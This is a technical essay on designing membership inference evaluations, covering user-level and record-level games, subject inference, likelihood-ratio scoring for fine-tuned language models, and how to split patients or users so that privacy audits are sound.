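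The choice of records can greatly affect how many queries an audit needs. Song and Shmatikov's audit did poorly with fewer than eight queries when the auditor chose texts at random. When the auditor chose the texts with the rarest words, one query was enough for an accurate verdict on two of the three models.

Careless wording can also leave the adversary without any training records. In the user-level game that Johansson and colleagues define, the challenger draws the challenge from the user's distribution π_u. New draws from π_u may not include any training records, which would make the game one of user inference. In their main experiments, however, the adversary received exactly the recordings the model had trained on, so a game meant to match those experiments should draw the challenge from the user's training dataset.

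### When the hospital trained on 10 of 100 recordings

The proof also fails if the hospital trained on only some of the patient's recordings, because a recording picked at random from the challenge may not be one of them. To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose an attack gives each recording an independent score with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is 0.5 for training recordings and 0 for all others. On single recordings, this weak attack has an AUC of 0.64.

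The adversary holds all 100 of a patient's recordings and averages their scores, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. The table compares the patient with someone with no recordings in the training data.

| Training recordings out of 100 | Expected average score | Distance from a non-member, in standard deviations | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 5 | above 0.999 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.96 |
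| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

If 10 of the user's 100 recordings were used in training, an adversary who averages over all 100 does no better than a record-level adversary with one recording. Noise from the other 90 cancels the benefit of having ten useful ones. If k of N recordings were used in training, averaging multiplies the single-record distance by k/√N, so it helps only when k is greater than √N. An adversary who knew which ten were used in training would reach an AUC of 0.87.

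The adversary does worse if it also has only part of the collection. Suppose it holds ten of the 100 recordings, chosen independently of the ten the hospital used. The two sets have a 33% chance of not overlapping, and the AUC falls to about 0.54. This user-level game is harder than the record-level one.

In practice, scores from one patient are usually correlated, which makes averaging less effective. But a model trained on ten of a patient's recordings may also do better on the other 90, which helps the adversary.

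The number of training records matters, as well as their share of the collection. Kandpal and colleagues added artificial users to a set of news articles, with a short phrase repeated in all of each user's documents, and attacked the resulting model with other documents from the same users. The attack's AUC was 77% when the model had trained on 100 documents per user, and close to chance when it had trained on five.

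### Deciding what "member" means

In the game of Mahloujifar and colleagues, either all of the user's data D* goes into training or none of it does. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in practice, since a trainer may take only a sample of each user's data. If training includes only 10 of a patient's 100 recordings, for example, whoever writes the game has to choose a rule for whether that patient counts as a member.

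The most common rule counts a user as a member if any of their records was in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues define their attacker's goal this way, as does *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning*. The patient is a member under this rule. It suits a patient who never gave permission, or who asked the hospital to delete everything, because even one recording in the training data would be a violation.

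If membership requires all of the records, the same patient is a non-member. This rule might suit a dispute over whether someone copied an entire collection. If membership requires a stated fraction of the records, the patient is a member at a cutoff of 5% but not at 25%. Whether an adversary who answers "member" is right therefore depends on the rule, even when the model and data are the same.

The rule also determines who counts as a non-member, which can make the game hard to win for reasons unrelated to privacy. Taken literally, the "all records" rule makes a patient with 99 of 100 recordings in training a non-member. In the simple model above, that patient is only 0.05 standard deviations from one with all 100, so an adversary could hardly tell them apart. Yet the same attack almost perfectly distinguishes a patient with all 100 recordings in training from one with none. A hospital that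 ran the 99-against-100 version could therefore report excellent privacy for a model that leaks a lot about who was in its training data. A cutoff at half has the same problem with patients just above and just below it.

It is better to compare training on some of the user's records with training on none. If b = 0, the challenger puts k randomly chosen records from D* into the training set. If b = 1, it uses no records from D* and puts in another user's records instead. The adversary receives all of D* but doesn't learn which records the challenger chose, and the game must state whether the adversary knows k. The hospital can run the game for several values of k and report the results side by side. Setting k = 100 gives the original game. Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest a similar variant in which the trainer takes a random subset of every user's data.

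The adversary's threshold needs to change along with the rule. Song and Shmatikov trained models on part of each user's data, holding back 10% to 50%, and then ran the audit on all of it. As the held-back share grew, the audit missed more members for the translation and dialogue models, and at 50% it missed nearly all of them for the translation model. The AUC stayed high, however, so the scores still separated members from non-members. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the audit missed members because its classifier had learned its threshold from shadow models trained on all of each member's data.

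The same thing happens in the simple model. An adversary who expects either all of a patient's recordings or none of them to be in training would put the threshold halfway, at an average score of 0.25. It would identify over 99% of patients whose recordings were all in training, half of those with 50 in training, and about 2% of those with ten. Mahloujifar and colleagues deal with this by having the adversary sample each user's data the same way when it trains its shadow models. The attack then relies on a wider range of word pairs, so some are likely to have been in the training data.

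Low shares of training data remain difficult to detect. *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models* (2025) tested sets of images in which 30%, 50% or 100% were training data. A test that judged each set as a whole was about 92% accurate at 30%, while methods based on single images quickly got worse as the share fell. However, the lowest share tested was three times the share in the hospital's example.

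Another option is to have the adversary estimate the fraction of the user's records used in training, rather than answer yes or no. Łapacz and colleagues argue for this because US fair-use law considers the "amount and substantiality of the portion used". However, the law means the portion of a copyrighted work, not the share of someone's collection, so a trainer who takes ten whole photographs out of 100 has used all of ten works. On one large image generator, their estimates were off by an average of about six percentage points. An error of that size would matter little for a patient with 60% of their recordings in training, but for a patient with 10% it is more than half of the true fraction. They also left out the case where the true fraction is zero, so a small estimate can't settle whether the hospital used any of a patient's recordings.

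## Writing the game when the adversary has only other samples from the user

Suppose one of the hospital's patients moves to another city, where a clinic makes its own recordings of the patient's heart. The clinic wants to know whether the hospital trained its model on this patient's data. It can't play the user-level game, because it has only its own recordings of the patient and has never had the hospital's.

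Most outsiders probably have only other samples from the user. Someone who corresponds with an office worker has some of the worker's emails, but not necessarily the ones the employer used for training. *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning* describes an investigator who wants to know whose pictures were used to train a surveillance system. The system may keep capturing pictures and retraining its model, so the investigator can't practically get the training pictures, but may well be able to get other pictures of the same people. Kandpal and colleagues call this variant of the game user inference, and others call it subject membership inference.

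User inference can work with only other samples from the user because a model that trained on some of a person's records often does better on that person's other records too. This complicates the record-level game. Liu and colleagues, who studied near-copies of news articles, point out that when a record is absent from the training data, the model may or may not have trained on related records. The task in user inference is to tell those two cases apart.

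### From a dataset to a distribution

Salem and colleagues define the game for n users who each supply k records. The target user's records come from a distribution π*, which is a parameter of the game.

1. The challenger flips a fair coin to get b.
2. The challenger draws n users from Q, the distribution over users, and gets their distributions π₁ to πₙ.
3. The challenger draws k records from each of the first n − 1 users.
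4. If b = 0, the challenger draws k more records from π*. If b = 1, it draws them from πₙ.
5. The challenger trains a model on all the records.
6. The adversary receives the model, the training algorithm, Q, π*, n and k, and guesses b.

As in the user-level game, b = 0 means the target is a member, and b = 1 means another user takes the target's place. But π* replaces the fixed dataset D*, so the challenger draws new records from the target in every round, and the adversary never learns which ones.

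Giving the adversary all of π* gives it more than a real adversary would have, since nobody can completely describe the recordings a patient's heart could produce. A more realistic version of step 6 provides m fresh recordings drawn from π*, and the results must then include the value of m. The challenger should also check that none of these recordings duplicates a training record. If a person's records often repeat, as weekly shopping baskets might, an independent draw can be identical to a training record, and the adversary is then partly playing the easier game.

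Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022) use a slightly different setup in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*. They fix the group of other people, and the adversary has to tell whether the model was trained on samples from that group alone or from the group plus the target. Nobody replaces the target when they are left out, so the hospital doesn't need a 61st patient.

In either version, the challenger should draw a fixed number of records from each person. If it drew from one pooled mixture, the target might contribute nothing, even in rounds that count them as a participant. With 61 equally likely patients and 100 recordings in total, this would happen in about 19% of those rounds.

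### Why this counts as distribution inference

Salem and colleagues classify the subject game as distribution inference, separately from the user-level game. Distribution inference attacks reveal something about where the training data came from, such as the proportion of women in it, without targeting any particular record. In the general game, the challenger flips a coin to choose between two distributions, trains a model on samples from the chosen one, and asks the adversary which it was. In the subject game, the two distributions are mixtures, only one of which includes the target. Salem and colleagues add that the adversary's goal is still to infer membership, because the target's presence is the only difference between the two mixtures.

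An adversary with only other samples from a person can detect only what is particular to that person. If every patient's recordings came from the same distribution, the two mixtures would be identical, and no adversary could do better than guessing, even with the model's weights and unlimited computing power. The user-level game doesn't have this limit. Mahloujifar and colleagues could detect randomly grouped emails because their adversary held the emails that the model had trained on.

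### Handwriting and Shakespeare

Suri and colleagues tested the idea on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters from 3,500 people. They trained an image classifier on 1,750 of the writers and kept the other 1,750 as non-members. Each writer supplied about 140 images. The model trained on half of each member's images, and the adversary received the other half.

The main attack counts how many of a writer's images have a loss below a threshold and classifies the writer as a member if the count is high enough. To set the thresholds, the adversary needs some writers whose membership it already knows. Another variant is for adversaries who see the model after every round of training. It counts how often the total loss on a writer's images fell from one round to the next, and it did slightly better, usually by a negligible amount.

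The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of membership guesses that are correct with the share of members found. An adversary who labels every candidate a member scores 0.67 when half of them are members, so 0.67 is the baseline. With ordinary training, the attack scored at least 0.85 on images that were not used to train the model. It scored only slightly higher on the exact training images.

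When several parties trained the model jointly, the gap between the two attacks was smaller still. The attack on unseen images was right 82% of the time and found 89% of members, which implies that it also misclassified about a quarter of non-members as members, for an advantage of roughly 0.64. The main experiments assumed that the adversary knew the membership status of 100 writers. The attack was close to guessing when the adversary knew the status of only one writer, but five gave an F1 score of up to about 0.8.

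Suri and colleagues trained a model to predict the next letter in the lines of 330 characters from Shakespeare's plays and used another 330 characters as non-members. With other lines from the same characters, the attack was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Their explanation is that all of Shakespeare's characters use the alphabet in much the same way, so the model learns nothing particular to any of them. That is consistent with the 50%, but it doesn't fully explain why the attack was right only 51% of the time when it had the exact training lines, since an adversary with those can succeed even if everyone writes alike. The model apparently memorized very little, or a loss threshold was too crude to detect what it had memorized.

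To see what makes the difference, they also generated artificial people, each a random cloud of data points, and ran 720 combinations of data, model and training set-up. In about half of the combinations the attack did no better than guessing, and in the rest it scored as high as 0.95. The riskiest combinations had data with 1,000 dimensions, people whose data points often repeated, models with at least three hidden layers, and at least 20 rounds of training. (The adversary in these runs knew the status of a large number of people, so the scores are close to a worst case.)

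### What the exact records add

*User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning* directly measured how much exact records help the attacker. It attacks a model that recognizes people across camera images by turning each image into a point, so that pictures of the same person land close together. Pictures of people from the training data form tighter clusters, even when the model never trained on those particular pictures. The attack measures how tight a person's cluster is, so it needs several pictures of each person.

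The experiments used two image collections, each with 150 members and 150 non-members. The table shows the attack's accuracy as training images replaced the fresh ones.

| Share of the adversary's pictures that were training pictures | Market-1501 | PRID-2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.9% | 74.3% |
| 50% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
| 100% | 91.7% | 78.1% |

Giving the adversary the exact training pictures, rather than other pictures of the same people, improved the attack by 25 percentage points on Market-1501 but by only about four on PRID-2011. The PRID-2011 images were captured along people's paths as they walked past cameras, so a new picture may be nearly identical to a training picture taken a moment earlier, which would explain the smaller gain. The same thing would happen with overlapping ten-second windows of a heart recording. A hospital that wants to know what the out-of-town clinic could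 do should give the adversary recordings from a different day than the training recordings.

### Two meanings of "user", and a table of names

Suri and colleagues use the term "subject" because "user" already had another meaning in federated learning, where several parties train one model together without sending each other their raw data. Each party is called a user. If the parties are phones, each user usually corresponds to one person. If they are hospitals, one patient may have records at several of them. Protecting each "user" then means protecting each hospital's contribution, which is not the same as protecting each patient.

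Most federated experiments on the handwriting data treat each writer as a user, which gives a federation of 3,500 users. Suri and colleagues instead split each writer's images across 16 users. The adversary wins by detecting the writer's presence anywhere in the federation. Models that the 16 users trained separately leaked much less about the writers than a model trained on all users' data. The joint model leaked about as much when trained by federated learning as when trained on the pooled images.

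The names for the two games conflict as well.

| Source | Adversary holds the training records | Adversary holds only other samples | A "user" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | User-level membership inference | User inference | A person or other source of records |
| *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning* | User-level membership inference | User-level membership inference | A person |
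| Salem and colleagues | User-level membership inference | Subject-level distribution inference | A person |
| Suri and colleagues | Subject membership inference, item-based | Subject membership inference, distribution-based | A party in the federation |

### A score for language models

Kandpal and colleagues wanted an attack that works on large language models, where training shadow models takes too much computation. A single fine-tuning run of even their smaller model took about 16 hours on a data-centre chip. The attacker would also need enough of the person's writing to train shadow models on some of it and test on the rest.

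A language model assigns a probability to a document by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). Let p(x) denote the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to document x. A high p(x) alone is weak evidence that the model was fine-tuned on the person's data, because any model gives a high probability to bland text in common words. The attacker therefore compares p(x) with p_ref(x), the probability from a reference model that hasn't trained on the person's data, such as the same model before fine-tuning.

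The question the attacker would like to answer is whether the model belongs to the set of models trained on this person's data. No standard test exists for a question that broad, so Kandpal and colleagues substitute a narrower one: do the attacker's m documents look more like text generated by the fine-tuned model or by the reference model? For that question, a classical result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best possible test. The attacker divides the probability of all m documents under one model by their probability under the other, and compares the result with a threshold. If the documents are independent, the logarithm of this ratio is a sum with one term for each document. Dividing by m makes people with different numbers of documents comparable:

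Score = average over the m documents of [log p(x) − log p_ref(x)].

The score measures how much fine-tuning improved the model's predictions of this person's writing. Suppose three of a person's emails have log-probabilities of −100, −212 and −148 under the reference model and −95, −210 and −140 after fine-tuning. The improvements are 5, 2 and 8, and the score is 5.

The lemma guarantees only that the test is best for the substitute question. A real person's emails didn't come from either model, and emails in one thread aren't independent, so although the score is a sensible choice, a better one could exist.

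### Who is most exposed

Kandpal and colleagues also worked out what the score depends on in an idealized case. They assume that a fraction α of the fine-tuning data comes from user u, with distribution π_u, and the rest comes from the mixture of everyone else's distributions, π₋ᵤ. They also assume that the fine-tuned model exactly reproduces the full mixture, α·π_u + (1 − α)·π₋ᵤ, and that the reference model exactly reproduces π₋ᵤ.

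Let R(x) = π_u(x)/π₋ᵤ(x), how many times likelier this user is than the others to write x. The ratio of the two models' probabilities for x is 1 + α(R(x) − 1). As the number of documents grows without limit, the score converges to the average of log[1 + α(R(x) − 1)] over the user's writing, which two inequalities bound.

- Since log(1 + t) is never more than t, the score is at most α times the average of R(x) − 1. That average is the χ² divergence between π_u and π₋ᵤ, a measure of how different they are.
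- Since the fine-tuned model gives x a probability greater than α·π_u(x), the ratio is greater than α·R(x), and the score is greater than log α plus the average of log R(x). That average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of difference.

Together:

log α + KL(π_u‖π₋ᵤ) < score ≤ α · χ²(π_u‖π₋ᵤ).

To see when each side matters, suppose that all of a user's emails are about falconry and that everyone who writes about falconry does so in the same way.

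| User's share of the data | Share of other people's emails about falconry | Lower bound | Score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.30 | 2.40 | 9.99 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1 in 2 | −3.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the user had taken no part, the two models would be the same and the score would be exactly 0. In the top row, fine-tuning makes the user's emails about eleven times more probable, which is easy to detect. If the user supplies a tenth as much data, the score falls to 0.69. In the bottom row, half of everyone's emails are about falconry, and the user's participation is almost undetectable. Risk therefore grows with the user's share of the data and with how distinctive the user is.

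These models still reveal the falconer, even though they are perfect and so haven't memorized any individual email. I expect this part of the result to surprise a model owner most.

 

The bounds apply to the average score and don't cover how much individual documents' scores vary around it, so they can't be converted into an error rate. In practice, the attacker's reference is also usually the model before fine-tuning, which wasn't trained on the other users' data either. Fine-tuning on office emails improves predictions of almost any office email, so non-members get positive scores too, and the attacker has to work out how high a score must be to suggest membership.

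### Results on emails, news and comments

Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an openly available language model, using three collections: emails from 136 Enron employees, articles from 2,839 news websites (CC News), and comments from 5,194 Reddit accounts. In CC News, each website counts as a user. The fine-tuning data came from half of the users in each collection. The attacker received 10% of each user's documents, which the model never trained on.

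| Collection | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives | Members found at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 88% | 4.4% | 27.9% |
| CC News | 66% | 4.3% | 11.0% |
| Reddit | 56% | 1.5% | 7.1% |

This order is consistent with the bound. Enron has few users, each with a large share of the data, and its emails contain names and signatures. Reddit has many users with small shares, and a comment may contain little that identifies its writer. Shrinking the Reddit dataset to about half its size, which increased each user's share, raised the AUC from 56% to 60%. On CC News, making a website's text more distinctive by inserting the same five-token phrase into all of its articles raised the AUC from 63% to 69%.

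The Enron figure of 4.4% at a 1% false positive rate deserves caution because it corresponds to three people. With about 68 non-members, a single false positive would exceed 1%, so the attacker could make none.

On CC News, the AUC rose only from 62.0% with one document per website to 68.1% with fifty. Averaging fifty documents should have removed most of the noise in individual documents, so the main obstacle is probably that websites differ from one another. Fine-tuning on news helps the model more with some non-member websites than with others, and adding more articles doesn't change that.

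Part of the CC News result may reflect duplicate articles rather than user inference. About 11% of the articles were exact duplicates of others from the same website, so some of the attacker's "fresh" articles probably had word-for-word copies in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues had already removed exact duplicates from the other two collections. They present removing them from CC News as a defence, and it lowered the AUC from 65.7% to 59.1%. The lower number is arguably the better estimate of what an attacker can do with new articles.

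(Both this study and that of Suri and colleagues also tried record-level differential privacy, which weakened the attacks without stopping them.)

### Overfitting to users

Kandpal and colleagues compared the model's loss on new documents from training users with its loss on documents from users it had never seen. As fine-tuning went on, the loss kept falling for the training users and rose for the others. They call this user-level overfitting. It differs from ordinary overfitting because the model fits the users it trained on, beyond their particular training documents. The rank correlation between the attack's AUC and the gap between the two losses was at least 99.4% in every collection.

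A hospital could easily overlook this if it checks its model on held-back recordings from its own 60 patients, because the loss on those recordings also goes down. It would see the gap only by testing on recordings from other patients. Stopping training early doesn't help much. On CC News, the attack reached 95% of its final AUC after 5% of the fine-tuning. Suri and colleagues found a similar pattern on handwriting, with the risk already high after two rounds of training.

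The attack worked about as well on a larger model. GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters predicted articles from all the websites better, but the gap between training websites and others was about the same (0.57, against 0.53 for the small model), and so was the AUC (65.3% against 65.8%). Record-level attacks, by contrast, usually get stronger as models grow. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because it covers only two model sizes on one collection, and both models are very small by current standards.

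### Known non-members and later documents

An attacker who uses the score still has to choose a threshold. Liu, Zou and Zhu (2026), in *Source-balanced Capped Fisher*, set it using sources known to have contributed nothing to the fine-tuning. A source can be a person, an account or a website, and it counts as a participant if at least one of its documents was used in the fine-tuning. The auditor scores the known non-participants in the same way as the target and accuses the target only if few of them score as high. Their method for combining documents limits how much any one document can add to the verdict.

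They fine-tuned the same small GPT-Neo model on the three earlier kinds of text and on comments by Chromium browser developers, and gave the auditor at most 16 unseen documents per source.

| Collection | AUC, plain average | AUC, capped Fisher | Participants found at a 5% target for false positives | Participants found at a 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 0.807 | 0.831 | 11.3% | 32.9% |
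| CC News | 0.631 | 0.635 | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Reddit | 0.644 | 0.646 | 8.8% | 17.2% |
| Chromium | 0.618 | 0.635 | 8.9% | 21.8% |

The gains over a plain average are small. The more useful result is that the false positive rates were close to or below their targets, so an auditor could state in advance how often it would accuse an innocent party. However, most participants go undetected, and if one website in ten had participated, only about a quarter of the accusations at the 5% target on CC News would be correct.

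The guarantee on false positives assumes that a target who didn't participate is interchangeable with the known non-participants. Liu, Zou and Zhu suggest using accounts created after the fine-tuning as non-participants, since they certainly contributed nothing. But new accounts may discuss newer topics than old ones, making them a poor comparison. An additional experiment partly addresses this by training only on documents from before a cutoff date and scoring only later documents, for both targets and non-participants. With a 10% target for false positives, the audit still found 22.8% of participants on Enron, 19.9% on CC News and 17.7% on Reddit. The out-of-town clinic is in a similar position, because all its recordings date from after the patient left the hospital.

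### When the adversary has only a name

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, give the adversary no samples at all. The adversary has only the name of a person or organization, a few clues such as associated people and places, and the text that the model generates. It must decide whether the training data contained information related to that person or organization. Zhu and Yang call this entity-level membership inference.

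Here, a member is anyone the training data mentions, regardless of who wrote it, whereas in user inference a member is someone whose records were used in training. A politician who never posted online can therefore be a member, while a prolific anonymous commenter may not be one in any way this test could detect.

The attack repeatedly asks the model who the person is, each time varying the order of the clues, which clues it includes, or the randomness of the model's output. It then measures how similar the answers are. If the model was trained on text about the person, its answers should keep repeating the same facts; otherwise they will be made up. A classifier trained on known members and non-members uses the similarities to predict whether the person is a member.

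Zhu and Yang used people with Wikipedia pages in the training data of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, as members. On the 7-billion-parameter version, shuffling the clues gave an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.80 for the best record-level method they adapted to the task. At a 1% false positive rate, shuffling found at most 30.5% of members, while varying which clues to include found up to 72.5%. Organizations were harder to detect, with a best AUC of 0.89. Shuffling reached an AUC of 0.94 on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model whose training data they couldn't check.

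These numbers are hard to interpret because of how Zhu and Yang constructed the non-members. For each one, they joined the first half of one person's name to the second half of another's and took the clues from unrelated Wikipedia pages. Each member's clues all came from a single page that the model had trained on, so an adversary could win by noticing whether the clues belong together. The mismatch was evidently detectable, since Qwen often replied that the list looked like a random assortment of names and dates. A private person whom the training data never mentions would have clues that do belong together, such as their employer, town and relatives, and these results don't show how often the attack would wrongly label such a person a member. A better test would use true clues about real people who are absent from the training data.

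## Splitting users into training, validation, test and auxiliary sets

Zhu and Yang's invented people gave themselves away because members and non-members came from different processes. A hospital can avoid this by using real patients and letting chance decide which of them become members. For its 60 patients, the challenger proceeds in this order:

1. Assign whole patients uniformly at random to four parts: 12 training, 12 validation, 12 test and 24 auxiliary.
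2. For each training patient, hold back a random fifth of the recordings.
3. Only now cut the recordings into records, such as ten-second windows.
4. Train the model on the training patients' remaining records, using the validation patients to decide when to stop.
5. Flip a coin. For a member, pick a random training patient. For a non-member, pick a random test patient.
6. Give the adversary that patient's records in the user-level game, or one of them at random in the record-level game. Never present a held-back record as a member.

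Step 1 uses the proportions of Johansson and colleagues, who divided 100 patients into groups of 20, 20, 20 and 40. Training patients supply the members and test patients supply the non-members. The adversary gets the auxiliary patients' data and can train shadow models on it without using anyone who might appear in a challenge.

The hospital has to split users into sets before cutting their time series into windows, because the windows overlap. In Johansson and colleagues' data, each window of 120 time steps shared 119 with the next. If the hospital cut first and then shuffled the windows into sets, nearly every "non-member" would have an almost identical window in the training data.

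The split leaves a small hospital with few patients in each set. With 12 test patients, wrongly labeling one as a member gives a false positive rate of 8.3%. The model also trains on only 12 patients, so the game probably overstates the risk, as the half-split protocol does.

### Why validation patients sit out the game

Under early stopping, the hospital checks the model's loss on the validation patients after each pass through the training data and stops training once that loss no longer improves. The hospital thus picks a version that does well on those patients' recordings, although it never fits the model's weights to them. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) describes such a model as tuned on information from both the training and the validation set.

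Validation patients are therefore a poor choice of members. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) tested this with a training method that needs a validation set for its loss function. With validation records labelled as members and test records as non-members, every attack had an advantage below 1% on every dataset. Suppose an attack flags 80% of training patients and 10% of everyone else. If the hospital counted its 12 validation patients as members too, the true positive rate would drop to 45% and the advantage from 0.70 to 0.35.

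Validation patients aren't clean non-members either, because choosing the version with the lowest loss on them pushes their losses slightly below those of patients whose data wasn't used, making them look a little more like members. The effect is probably tiny with thousands of validation records, but a chance fit is more likely with only 12 patients. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) also notes that, in theory, every access to sensitive data during training can add to the privacy loss. A validation patient who asks whether the hospital used their data should be told yes. It is simplest to leave validation patients out of the challenge.

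### Three kinds of challenge recording

Once the hospital has split its patients and held back some recordings, a challenge can be a recording the model trained on, a held-back recording from a training patient, or a recording from a patient the model has never seen. Suppose an attack flags them at these (invented) rates:

| Challenge recording | Model trained on it | Model trained on this patient | Share flagged |
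|---|---|---|---|
| Training recording | Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Held-back recording | No | Yes | 70% |
| Unseen patient's recording | No | No | 10% |

The record-level game in steps 5 and 6 compares training recordings with unseen patients' recordings, as Johansson and colleagues' version does. The attack's advantage is 0.70, which looks like strong evidence that the model remembers individual recordings. But the attack flags held-back recordings nearly as often, and the model has never seen those. At any fixed threshold, the advantage splits into two parts:

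0.80 − 0.10 = (0.80 − 0.70) + (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.10 + 0.60.

Only the 0.10 reflects memory of the recording, since the 0.60 comes from recognising the patient. A model that had learned what each training patient's heartbeat looks like but kept nothing about any particular recording would still give the adversary an advantage of 0.60. An adversary who could identify patients from their recordings and had a list of the 12 training patients would win every round without querying the model.

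To isolate memorization of individual recordings, the hospital should rerun the record-level game with held-back recordings from the training patients as the non-members. Both sides then involve the same patients and model, and the recordings differ only in whether the model trained on them. The original version is still a valid test of whether someone with one recording can tell a training patient's from a stranger's, but its result shouldn't be reported as record-level memorization.

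The hospital must select the held-back recordings at random. If it held back each patient's latest ones, an adversary could infer membership from the date. The hospital should also hold back whole recordings, ideally from separate days.

Liu and colleagues ran the same comparison with near-copies in place of a patient's other recordings. They varied whether the exact record was in training and, independently, whether a near-copy was. The table gives the AUC for each comparison.

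| Model and data | Exact record in or out, no near-copies | Near-copies in or out, exact record absent | Exact record in or out, near-copies present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, news articles | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Classifier, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Language model, short news items | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Classifier, the same news items | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The last column corresponds to the held-back control. For classifiers it is close to chance, because near-copies teach the model almost everything the exact record would have. A language model keeps lowering its loss on the exact sequence of words each time it sees it, so the record leaves a trace of its own. The bottom two rows use the same underlying model and the same texts, which makes the training task the likely cause. A hospital model that assigns diagnoses might therefore pass the held-back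 control easily while one that predicts the next few seconds of a heartbeat fails it. (A patient's recordings are usually less alike than near-copies, so the contrast may be weaker.)

The control also matters to anyone who later uses the attack as evidence. Liu and colleagues show that the false positive rate in practice is a weighted average over the two kinds of non-member. In the example, if a quarter of the untrained recordings that people ask about come from training patients, the rate is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 70% = 25%, not the 10% that a test on unseen patients would suggest. A stricter threshold can fix this, but the attack then detects far fewer members. On the news articles, lowering the worst-case false positive rate from 88% to 5% also lowered the detection rate for members with near-copies in training from 99% to 17%.

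### Why a random split gives nothing away

A uniformly random split guarantees that an adversary without the model can't beat guessing. Let b = 1 stand for a member, and take any patient u. For u to be the challenge, u has to land in the right part and then be the one of 12 that the challenger picks:

P(challenge is u | b = 1) = 12/60 × 1/12 = 1/60

P(challenge is u | b = 0) = 12/60 × 1/12 = 1/60.

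The challenge is equally likely whichever way the coin fell, so seeing it leaves the odds of membership even. Any rule that uses only the challenge outputs "member" equally often in both cases, so its advantage is zero.

The patients don't need to resemble one another for this to work. The adversary could even know every record of all 60 patients, as long as it doesn't know the split. The sizes of the parts also cancel out, provided the challenger picks a patient first and then one of that patient's recordings. If it drew from the pooled recordings instead, parts of different sizes and patients with different numbers of recordings could together skew the odds.

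However, the guarantee is an average over all possible splits, and any one split can be unbalanced. If half of the 60 patients have some trait, the shares of training and test patients who have it will typically differ by about 21 percentage points. An adversary can exploit this difference by tuning an attack on known members, but not without knowing which group has the larger share. Redrawing the split several times is therefore worthwhile, as Johansson and colleagues did for each of their five runs.

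*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld et al., 2026) treats the game as a medical trial. Including a record in training is the treatment, and the attack's score on that record is the outcome. If the challenger flips a coin for each record and trains a new model each time, the game is a randomized trial, and the usual advantage equals the causal effect of including the record.

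Training one model on a random selection of records is still a randomized trial, but with interference, because each record's inclusion changes the model that scores all the others. Vaccine trials have the same problem, since vaccinating one person also protects the neighbours. The loss-based estimate still converges on the right answer when no single training record affects the model much, as Even and colleagues prove. That condition is less plausible when the unit is a patient and each patient supplies a twelfth of a hospital's training data.

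Without random assignment, the evaluation is an observational study, and members may differ from non-members in ways unrelated to training.

### Splits that give the answer away

A hospital might split its data by date, training on earlier patients and testing on later ones, perhaps because the data arrived in that order. Any change in equipment or procedure between the two periods then distinguishes the non-members from the members. Even and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. A loss-based attack had an AUC of about 0.6 when the non-members were other Biden-era titles. With the same model and attack, the AUC rose above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration.

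Splitting users by site can let an adversary infer membership from differences between the sites. Suppose 90% of the training recordings but only 10% of the test recordings come from a campus with a noisy machine. An adversary who answers "member" whenever it detects noise has an advantage of 0.80 without using the model. Even and colleagues tested a similar split on CIFAR-10, where 90% of member images were clean and 90% of non-member images were noisy. A loss-based attack had an AUC of about 0.72, compared with 0.65 when both groups had the same mix.

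The hospital may prefer to train on the patients with the most recordings. In the user-level game, the adversary can then guess membership by counting the recordings it receives for each patient. A random split can accidentally create the same clue. If every patient has 100 recordings and the hospital holds back 20 from each training patient, the adversary receives 80 for each member and 100 for each non-member. The challenger should give the adversary the same number of recordings for every patient.

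One email can sit in several people's mailboxes, and one patient can be registered under two numbers. A test user may therefore hold records that the model trained on, which the game wrongly labels as non-members. Deleting shared records only from the test users makes things worse, because the deletion itself creates a difference between members and non-members. If a fifth of every worker's emails are company-wide announcements, and only members still have them, an adversary who answers "member" only for announcements gains an advantage of 0.20. The company should either remove shared emails from everyone before it splits the data, or keep people who share records in the same part. The second option fails when one announcement links the whole company, because everyone would then have to go in the same part.

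Real benchmarks have this flaw. Even and colleagues examined Pythia-12b, an open language model, on six text collections where removing duplicates had left members and non-members different. On scientific papers and computer code, most of the apparent membership signal disappeared once they corrected for the difference.

### Testing the split without the model

The hospital can test its split by training a classifier to tell members from non-members using only the recordings. The classifier never queries the audited model, so it should score at chance. If it scores above chance, the members' recordings differ systematically from the non-members'.

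Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, applied this test to published benchmarks for models that handle text and images. For images, they trained a shallow classifier on simple features such as colour histograms and texture patterns. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the data and scoring the rest, with a different fifth held out each time. The table compares the classifier's AUC with that of the best published attack, which could query the model.

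| Benchmark | Classifier without the model | Best published attack |
|---|---|---|
| VL-MIA-Flickr (images) | 0.991 | 0.942 |
| VL-MIA-DALL-E (images) | 0.999 | 0.840 |
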